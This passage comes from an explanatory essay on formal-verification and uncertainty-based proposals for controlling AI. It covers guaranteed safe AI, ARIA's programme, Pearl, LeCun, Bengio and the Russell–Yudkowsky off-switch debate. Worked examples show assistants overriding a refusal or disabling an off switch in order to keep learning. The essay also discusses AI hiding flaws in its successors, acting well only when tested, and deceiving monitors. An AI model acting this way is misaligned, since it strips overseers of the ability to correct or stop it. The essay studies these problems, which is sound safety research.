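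Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part. Among world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is level 2, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a limited time. The specification must be something the AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. Under the standard model, a machine can nearly always gain by pushing its score higher.

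### A car passing a stopped bus

In one of the paper's examples, the specification for a self-driving car is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The world model covers the car's own parts, the road, the weather and other road users. Experts write some of the model, and the rest comes from data. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup controller takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the road.

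Suppose the car is about to pass a bus at a stop, and somebody might step out from behind it. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person. The model does not predict what pedestrians will do, and says only that the chance of someone stepping out is at most 1 in 100. The other numbers are invented too:

| Speed | Chance that the car fails to stop in time | Highest risk the model allows | Verdict |
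|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| 20 km/h | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Allow |

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend listing a set of things people might do and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. They suggest this because a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to a human-level AI.

### Why a single prior can be unsafe

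The car could instead have learned a single probability that someone steps out, say 1 in 20,000, from ordinary streets. The estimated risk at 50 km/h would then be 1 in 2 million, and the verifier would allow that speed. But outside a school at the end of the day, the real chance might be 1 in 100, which makes the real risk a hundred times the limit. If every hypothesis the car considers assumes a constant rate, more driving only makes it more confident in the average rate.

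*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that an agent in the physical world should expect misspecification, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a list of hypotheses that included an exact description would be too large for the agent to handle.

Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of them, known as a credal set. The decision rule is to choose the action whose *worst* expected utility over the set is highest:

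best action = the action that maximises min E[utility], with the minimum taken over every distribution in the set

Suppose slowing down costs 1 and hitting someone costs 100,000. With the single probability of 1 in 20,000, driving at 50 km/h has an expected cost of 0.05 and slowing down costs about 1, so the car keeps its speed. If the set also contains the probability of 1 in 100, the worst expected cost is 10 at 50 km/h and 1.01 at 20 km/h, so the car slows down. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this rule of minimizing the worst expected cost follows from natural conditions on preferences, much as expected utility follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

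How well the rule works depends on which possibilities are in the set. If the set included the possibility that somebody *always* steps out, the risk at 20 km/h would be 1 in 100,000, and the verifier would reject that speed too. Bengio's cautious harm bound becomes overcautious for the same reason when it keeps too many theories.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, with Alexander Appel and others, has developed these ideas into a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary may pick a new distribution from that set each round.

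A hypothesis in this theory can be a partial law, such as "this car stops within 12 metres from 30 km/h". It can be true even though it leaves out pedestrians, and several such hypotheses can be true at once. So the agent's hypotheses don't need to include a complete description of the world, but they do need to include at least one law that always holds. If the road ices over, the stopping law is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

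Appel and Kosoy prove how fast such an agent can learn. For a true hypothesis M, let v(M) be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew M. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = T × v(M) − expected total reward

taking the worst environment that M permits. If each round is an episode of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, they prove that some algorithm keeps regret below roughly H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and four times as many episodes halve the bound. If the world turns out kinder than the worst case, the agent still gets about as much as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers, or more.

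The algorithm in the proof is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T is an open problem. The result also falls short of what control requires, because a bound on total regret permits serious mistakes while the agent learns. It also assumes that every episode starts afresh, which would not be possible after an irreversible catastrophe.

The theory also repairs a flaw in the simple worst-case rule. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and must guess whether it is red or black. A plan to guess black wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, while a plan to guess red might win on only 30, so the agent plans to guess black.

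Now it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution in the set and again looks at the worst case, red has a chance of at least one third, while black might have none. It switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

Infra-Bayesianism differs from ordinary credal sets by adding an offset to each distribution, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The offset records what the agent would have won in the cases now ruled out. With b black balls there are 60 − b yellow ones, so guessing black is worth b/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is still two thirds. Guessing red is worth 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which could be as little as one third, so the agent keeps to its plan. A verifier needs the agent to do this, because approving a plan means little if the machine will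 drop it halfway through.

### Models of what people want

A world model for a household robot must also cover the goals of the people it helps. Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write such models as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that makes some random choices. When run forwards, it simulates a person by picking a goal at random, planning a way to reach it, and producing actions and remarks. Inference works backwards from what a person did and said to the goals that would best explain it.

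Suppose a person is equally likely to want a gem behind a red door or one behind a blue door. They take a few steps that have a probability of 0.8 if they want the red door and 0.3 if they want the blue one. Then they ask an assistant, "Can you get me the key?", which fits both goals equally well. The steps raise the probability of the red door from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, so the assistant should probably bring the red key.

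Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant of this kind in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. The assistant treats the person as a cooperative planner who has a joint plan in mind and mentions only part of it. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan, and Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the evidence from their actions. It then chooses actions that minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal.

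The team tested the assistant with ambiguous instructions in a simulated household and a simulated puzzle with locked doors, keys and gems. They compared it with GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), a system that took instructions literally, and versions of the assistant that used only the person's actions or only their words. The full assistant identified goals more accurately and helped more than any of these, and its judgments were close to those of human raters.

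GPT-4V is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's systems would do. The more lasting advantage is that an engineer can read the assistant's list of goals with a probability beside each, whereas the Minecraft assistant's estimates come from a neural network. But the researchers supplied the list and the rules of the simulated world, and a person whose goal was missing from the list would be misread, as the traveller with dengue fever was.

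Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, bases his approach on active inference, a theory of the brain. An active inference agent has an explicit probabilistic model of the world, which represents its preferences as the outcomes it expects. It chooses actions that should bring those outcomes about or reduce its uncertainty. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Friston and colleagues claim that such agents could be aligned if they learned a good model of the world that included a good model of other people's preferences. They sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which an agent acts cautiously to minimise harm to others' well-being. The explicit model makes the agent's preferences easier to inspect, but the safety claim depends on the agent learning other people's preferences correctly, and the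 sketch does not show that it would.

### Can anyone write down the world, or harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a machine that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of meeting it in reality. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. They therefore suggest approving a machine for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check.

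They also argue that an AI could seize control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan to break into a data centre requires an accurate model of the data centre, whereas a proof that a machine will do no serious harm has to cover every route to harm, including accidental ones. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

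Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets regulators and outsiders see and dispute them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker reason to call the result a guarantee.

Harm is just as hard to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm would have loopholes, like any other slightly wrong objective. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification could instead require the machine to benefit the person in an assistance game, though this brings back the problem that people's behaviour may not reveal what they want.

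Narrower specifications avoid much of this. Engineers could aim for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. They can specify these without defining harm in general. Such guarantees would leave many possible causes of catastrophe unaddressed, but an off switch that provably works would be useful whatever the AI's goals were.

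### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, put £59 million into these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to make safe products for areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams joined the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

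In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand to develop the programme's machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models.

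ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on applications in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason for the change in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

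The programme has mostly produced groundwork so far. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which were meant to result in a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA has since closed several of them, including Kosoy's. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight newer projects, sharing £22 million, to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android phones.

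Containment is directly relevant to control, and the Hugging Face attack showed its importance. But most of the new work is on checking code that AI writes or protecting other systems from attackers who use AI. The programme's original claim that a gatekeeper could keep a capable AI within a specification in the physical world remains largely untested.

### What machine-written proofs change

The verifier's job used to look hopeless because people had to write the proofs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. AI can now write many proofs. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. Researchers have since used general-purpose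 AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original exactly.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one specialist who directed a fleet of AI agents on evenings and weekends. Within weeks they had designed a network chip, sent it for manufacture, and proved a theorem about it that dated from 1990. The paper concludes that at this speed, proofs save more work than they require, though it does not claim that other people would get the same result.

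People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Proofs about neural networks are harder, and a direct proof that a network will keep a power grid stable may be out of reach. ARIA's alternative is to have an AI search for a certificate, such as a measure of distance from safety that provably falls at every step. A certificate is hard to find but much easier to check.

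So machine-written proofs make the verifier's part considerably easier, but they help much less with the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, they are usually well formed but often don't match what the person meant. A proof based on a mistranslation gives false assurance. The survey also highlights an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

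A better prover also can't ensure that the world model is accurate. The zlib theorem needs almost no model of the world, because it concerns only what a program does to a file. The theorem about the car depends on how often people step out from behind buses, and a flawless proof that assumes a figure of 1 in 20,000 still gives the wrong result outside the school, where that figure doesn't hold. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine both. The remaining safeguard is the monitor, which compares the model with what the machine observes and hands over to a backup when they disagree. The monitor can prevent harm only if the disagreement appears early enough.

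## Why some researchers doubt that this gives control

Judea Pearl invented much of the mathematics behind these proposals, but he doesn't expect it to control machines that are more capable than people. He was more hopeful in *The Book of Why* (2018), where he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie discussed giving machines a form of regret. The machine could use a causal model to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and judge its conduct by the difference.

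Five years later, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether he still believed this. Pearl still expected engineers to use counterfactual logic to build regret and responsibility into general AI. But he now thought that a "new species" might decide to dominate the world however well people had programmed it. He had once compared AI to teenagers, who think faster than their parents but usually turn out well if they are educated. He gave up the comparison because these machines might think a hundred million times faster than people. He said he did not know how "to even begin to speak about how to control it".

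Another, simpler limitation of regret is that it depends on the objective. The recommender in the earlier example predicted 30 clicks from balanced posts and 40 from angry ones. If it had shown the balanced posts, its regret would be the ten clicks it missed. Counterfactual logic can work out what another action would have achieved, but somebody still has to supply the standard for judging the result.

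### A machine that experiments on people

Pearl gives his reasons most fully in his interview with The Peterman Post. Observation alone is rarely enough to tell what an action would do, so a machine that learns causes for itself has to act and see what happens. Babies do this in the crib, playing restlessly with their toys until they find out that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't. He thinks language models avoid the need to experiment by borrowing causal knowledge from human writing.

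Pearl thinks engineers will want machines to have an urge to control their environment, because environments change. But people are part of that environment, and they would seem to such a machine to act outside its control, so it would try to control them too. It might learn what they are afraid of and blackmail them, or turn them into something like pets.

Engineers could build a machine without curiosity, which Pearl compares to a monkey that works for bananas but never wonders how they grow. He believes such a machine would fall short of human-level intelligence, which he thinks requires curiosity and perhaps more. So on his account, a machine intelligent enough to be useful needs the same curiosity that makes it dangerous.

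Expected information gain, a standard measure of how much an experiment teaches, supports part of this argument. Suppose a household robot is 99% sure that a switch turns on the light, and 50% sure that its owner will give in if it ignores an order. On average, it would gain about 0.08 bits of information from trying the switch and one bit from ignoring the order. If it chose experiments only for their information, it would ignore the order.

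In a January 2026 episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, Harris described Russell's proposal to Pearl. Pearl called it "a nice frame" but said he saw nothing to stop a new species from bypassing such guidelines. He also dismissed risk estimates of 5% or 20%, because nobody has a theory that could predict whether people will be able to control these machines. His claim that no known barrier rules out a takeover is weaker than saying a takeover is likely.

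A machine bypasses a guideline when the guideline obstructs some other goal, but a machine in Russell's assistance game has no goal except helping the person, and it values learning only as a way to do that. Suppose a robot would have to ignore an order to run an experiment. Ignoring the order would annoy the owner, a loss of 5, but what the robot learned would let it provide 3 more in help later. A robot with Russell's objective would obey, because the experiment has a net value of −2. If its designers had added a reward of 4 for learning something new, the net value would be +2 and the robot would ignore the order.

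Pearl's argument is strongest against machines rewarded for curiosity itself. Designers could see the problem in a causal influence diagram, where a path would lead from the robot's decision through the owner's reaction to the utility. But the answer requires the robot to estimate correctly how much its owner minds, and does not address Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that such a machine may stop deferring once it has learned enough.

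In April 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Bengio whether a predictor that cannot run experiments would be less intelligent than an agent that can. Bengio replied that making the best prediction from the available data is one problem and choosing the next experiment is another. A good predictor can also estimate how much information an experiment would yield. Another part of the system could use those estimates to propose experiments, and a guardrail could reject the ones likely to harm people. The system would then learn causes without any component that seeks control.

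This would get around Pearl's dilemma if it worked, but it would probably slow the machine's learning. An experiment is informative when nobody knows how it will turn out, and in those cases estimates of harm are often poor too. A guardrail that blocks experiments when their potential harm is uncertain would rule out many of the most useful ones, especially those involving people.

Pearl still works on causal AI because he wants to understand human intelligence. He told The Peterman Post that a just and almighty robot might even be a good thing, though he said this was the first time he had thought about it.

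### LeCun's case against probability

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also wants machines to have a model of the world, but he thinks probability is the wrong tool for building one. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes energy-based models instead. Such a model gives each pair of x and y an energy F(x, y), a number that is low if the two fit together and high if they don't. For example, x could be the last few seconds of a video and y a possible continuation.

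Energies can be turned into probabilities with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / Σ exp(−F(x, y′))

where the sum covers every possible y′. The sum is the difficulty. A black-and-white picture of only 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, which is more than 10³⁰, and a video has vastly more. A planner that only needs to know which of two futures is more plausible can compare their energies and skip the sum.

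LeCun also argues that training a model to give real data the highest possible probability can damage it. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible images, so the model's energy surface develops deep, narrow canyons where they lie, and a nearly correct prediction can score as badly as an absurd one. His design avoids much of this by predicting a summary of what comes next, without details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

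LeCun relies on built-in objectives for control. His proposed machine has an "intrinsic cost", which its designers write and training never changes. A second, trainable component learns to predict future costs, and the machine plans actions that minimise the total. In later talks he added guardrail objectives that the machine would have to take into account in every plan, such as a rule that a kitchen robot must not swing its arms while holding a knife near people. A language model, by contrast, has only a trained tendency to behave well, which a clever prompt can sometimes overcome.

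LeCun disagrees with Pearl about where the wish to dominate comes from. He attributes it to human evolution and thinks machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. In a 2019 online debate with Russell and others, he said only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

Russell replies that a machine needs no such instinct, since even his coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. An intrinsic cost that never changes is also a fixed objective, and the theorem by Marklund and colleagues is a reason to avoid those. LeCun expects designers to improve the safeguards as flaws appear, much as legislators amend the laws that govern companies. That is reasonable as long as the flaws appear before the machine can do irreparable damage or resist being corrected.

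Energies also can't replace probabilities in a guardrail. Suppose a model of the waterworks gives an energy of 0 to "no outbreak" and 5 to "outbreak". The formula turns these into a 0.7% chance of an outbreak, which is below the city's limit of 1%. Halving or doubling every energy would leave the ranking unchanged, but halving would raise the chance to 7.6% and doubling would lower it to about 0.005%. A planner can work with any of these scales, but the city needs to know which is right to apply its limit. LeCun and four colleagues acknowledged in a 2006 tutorial that energies are uncalibrated in this way.

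Bengio's design also avoids part of the problem with the sum. His Predictor judges statements that are either true or false, so the sum for a single statement has only two terms. The difficulty returns when many statements must be consistent with one another, because 100 statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Bengio therefore has to rely on a trained network to approximate the answer, and LeCun's objection is a good reason to ask how accurate it will be.

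### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that a pattern recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then a more general method that made better use of growing computing power overtook it. His argument applies most directly to models people write by hand.

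Sutton's examples include chess, where a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to encode how good players think. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later began to displace those methods. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computation. He thinks researchers should build machines that can make discoveries as people do, instead of building in existing human knowledge.

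If he is right, a machine that depends on a causal graph or world model written by experts will fall behind one that learns everything from data. Companies would then use the machine that learns from data, and the safety of the other would make little difference. ARIA's decision to leave machine learning to the makers of general-purpose models partly supports this argument.

Sutton's history is not evidence against probabilistic methods. The speech programs that beat the hand-built ones in the 1970s were probabilistic. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, uses learning to estimate a person's goal and search to plan, the two methods Sutton recommends.

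Pearl would reply that trial and error also needs a model. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning takes a machine to "level one and three-fourths" of his three-level hierarchy. Such a machine can learn which of two chess moves works better, but in his view it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried. Chess programs do judge untried moves, though AlphaZero does so partly by searching ahead with the rules of chess, which people supplied. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model of the game. This supports Pearl's point that models are valuable, but also Sutton's point that people don't have to write them.

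Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a model used for checking only has to cover the ways the AI's actions could do harm, so it doesn't have to compete with the AI it checks. That is plausible for a DNA synthesiser, but much less so for a general assistant.

Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now accepts part of this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that defining harm in a formula is "essentially impossible" wherever people and society are involved. His own design, the Scientist AI, describes harm in ordinary language, and a large network learns what it means from data. He would train that network with the same basic methods as today's language models, changing only the training objective and how the data is presented. He would also adopt any improvements in architecture that AI companies make. If this works, Sutton's argument is a weak objection to the Scientist AI.

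### What it would cost to match the leading companies

The leading companies already control their models' behavior by training them on written principles and on feedback from people or other AI models, and by adding monitors to catch what training misses. Bengio calls this approach a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

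Wiblin presented the case for fixing the present approach rather than seeking a perfect design. If the present course carries a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing the worst mistakes would reduce it to 10%, those fixes would lower the risk by 40 percentage points. A perfect design would remove only the remaining 10. Wiblin called a 10% risk preposterous, but thought this comparison explained why many safety researchers prefer to work on the fixes.

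Bengio answered that researchers should work on both the fixes and an alternative, because nobody knows whether the fixes will work and an alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. His answer is a persuasive argument for some funding, but it doesn't show how a company in a race should divide its best people between the two.

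Much of the disagreement about cost comes from the fact that Bengio has several versions in mind:

| Version | What it would take | Bengio's view of the guarantee | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, fine-tuned as a guardrail | Much less than training from scratch | Lost, but probably safe enough | Soon, given enough engineers |
| Full-size predictor trained from scratch | Billions of dollars | Applies if the conditions hold | After smaller versions persuade funders |
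| Agent built on the predictor | About as much computing power as the leading models | He expects a similar one | Probably years |

The version that could be ready soonest therefore lacks the guarantee that distinguishes the proposal from what companies already do, as Bengio admits. He wants the programme to be useful even if time runs out before it is finished, and he hopes an early guardrail would reduce the risk enough to allow time to complete the rest of the work.

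Running costs depend on how capable the guardrail must be. Wiblin suggested that developing a Scientist AI as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the cost of computing, and Bengio agreed. A guardrail that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller, but Bengio warned that an agent may find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. Wiblin thought a weaker monitor could still be useful if it was independent. As far as he could tell, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which is odd if the company doesn't fully trust the model.

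At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio expected government money to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon, which he thought would be enough for a proof of concept. Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million, well short of the billions he thinks a full-scale model needs. Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions.

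For the proof of concept, LawZero plans to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether they deceive less as training continues. Showing that the fine-tuned models lose no ability may be harder. Bengio's team found that most openly available models score worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores would therefore not show whether the new objective was the cause.

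Bengio even expects his system to be more capable than a comparable ordinary model, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would surely invest in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies are too focused on competing to try anything but small changes to their current methods. He has since published the mathematics, so the first reason no longer applies. The second may well be true, but the method won't make companies' models safer if they are too busy to try it.

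Wiblin suggested that other customers could include a company that is behind in the current race, which would have less to lose from a new approach, and banks and armed forces, which need reliable systems. Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to pay for the most advanced version, so that no single company or country controlled it.

### Whether it could arrive in time

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics worry that AI is advancing so fast that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. This concern had grown by November 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. LawZero hopes to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and Bengio expects the agent to take years. If superintelligence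 did arrive within a year, companies might at best have an early guardrail.

Christiano does not think the companies' own methods are reliable either. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better scoring of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at around 10%, and higher if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

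A combination of methods might do better than any one of them. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. The failures probably aren't independent, because a machine that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others. People would also need to know which approach had worked. Low odds for the current approaches are no evidence that an untested one would do better.

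Patel says the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to control their successors while AI research is speeding up. Bengio considers this the most dangerous plan. An untrustworthy system could hide flaws in its successor's code that people would not find, and it might behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. He asks companies not to let any AI they don't trust design the next one. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they would not be in a position to slow down later. Such a pause would also give Bengio and others more time to find out whether their designs work.

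## Does an unsure machine stay correctable as it learns?

Researchers can examine Russell's design without building it. In the off-switch game, a machine lets a person stop it because it is unsure what the person wants. But the machine is also supposed to learn what the person wants, which makes it less unsure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this defeats the proposal. The institute's article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that once the machine has learned all it can from people, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to obey them.

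### How learning weakens the off switch

The assistant in the earlier example can cancel all of somebody's meetings, which is worth +10 if the plan is good and −20 if it is bad. If it asks first, the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e. When the assistant's probability that the plan is good is p, and acting looks better than doing nothing, it should ask as long as

e < 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asks if the person errs less than |
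|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Asking must also cause the person very little inconvenience. If the person never errs, the advantage of asking falls from 6 when the machine is 70% confident to 0.2 when it is 99% confident, so even a slight inconvenience would then outweigh it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves the general version. It uses the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which a person ranks acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The robot learns from a list of the person's rankings. The original game's results still hold, and if asking the person reduces utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even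 to a perfect person.

They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, while those with even a rough posterior sometimes did. This supports Russell's claim that deference requires uncertainty, but Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens once the robot is no longer uncertain.

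A machine can also take a person's advice without giving them control. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time and refuses to let the assistant cancel the meetings. If the assistant was 70% confident that cancelling is right, its confidence drops to 11%. Cancelling would now be worth −16.7, so it obeys. If it was 99% confident, its confidence drops only to 84%. Cancelling is still worth about 5.2, so the assistant will get around the refusal if it can. It has treated the refusal as evidence, as Russell's third principle requires, but the evidence is too weak to change its decision.

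Even the less confident assistant might resist if it had another way to learn. Suppose it could read a year of the person's messages and then decide for itself with a 1% error rate. Asking the person is worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35. Disabling the switch, reading the messages and then deciding is worth 7 − 13 × 0.01 = 6.87. The assistant has a reason to disable the switch while it is still quite unsure about the plan, because it expects to know better than the person soon.

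### Can designers keep the machine unsure?

MIRI's article argues that giving the machine uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not keep it correctable. Once the machine has nothing left to learn, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, like the medical program that could never learn how bad the side effects were. That average works like a fixed objective.

Designers could instead try to make people's behaviour uninformative, so that it fits every remaining hypothesis about what they want. But the machine would then have reason to defer only if that behaviour is fairly good under all those hypotheses, and a capable machine could probably find something better under all of them. For example, if it thinks people want either paperclips or staples, filling half the universe with each will score higher on average than anything people are likely to do.

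Designers also could not easily fix a bad prior later. The machine expects its present prior to lead it to the right answer, so its reason to resist a change of prior is the same as an ordinary machine's reason to resist a change of objective.

Yudkowsky wants a machine that takes an attempt to stop it as a sign that its own reasoning will go wrong *even after* it has taken the attempt into account. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't produce this belief, because a Bayesian machine that learns it was mistaken corrects its estimate and then trusts the corrected one.

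### Russell's reply

Russell and his co-authors accept that a machine should sometimes overrule people. If the assistant is right to be 99% sure, cancelling the meetings after the person refuses helps that person on average. A machine that had learned people's preferences correctly would disobey only when obeying would hurt them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell said that MIRI's argument assumes a machine certain of something very bad, which could happen only if its designers gave the truth a prior of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain, because it stops exploring when it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting. If its average estimate is far from what people value, he argued, acting on it could destroy everything they care about.

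Russell also questioned the option of disabling the switch to go on learning. Continuing to observe is itself a plan that people may not want, since it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. The machine should therefore ask about it too, unless it is sure that observing is harmless. This is a good answer if the person is the best judge of whether the plan is harmless, but it doesn't help if the machine expects to become a better judge than the person, as the assistant with access to the messages did.

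In another reply, Russell supposed that the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that a machine maximising the second function would still give people at least 99.9% of the best possible result. That is probably far more than they could achieve alone. The 99.9% figure is true by definition, but designers cannot measure the difference in advance, and an objective that looks nearly right can still lead to disaster.

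They also disagreed about how much it helps to give the machine a rule for learning preferences instead of the preferences themselves. Russell compared this to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule is probably much simpler than the preferences, but said nobody knows the right one. The comparison makes Russell's position look stronger than it is, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and there is no such check for a list of human preferences.

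Astral Codex Ten concluded that Yudkowsky is right if the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. The dispute is then about the machine's model of people rather than the off switch, and there are some results on such models.

### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming mistake can remove a robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL is the older name for the assistance game, and an incorrigible machine resists correction.) The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, the robot's reward function has a plus where it should have a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

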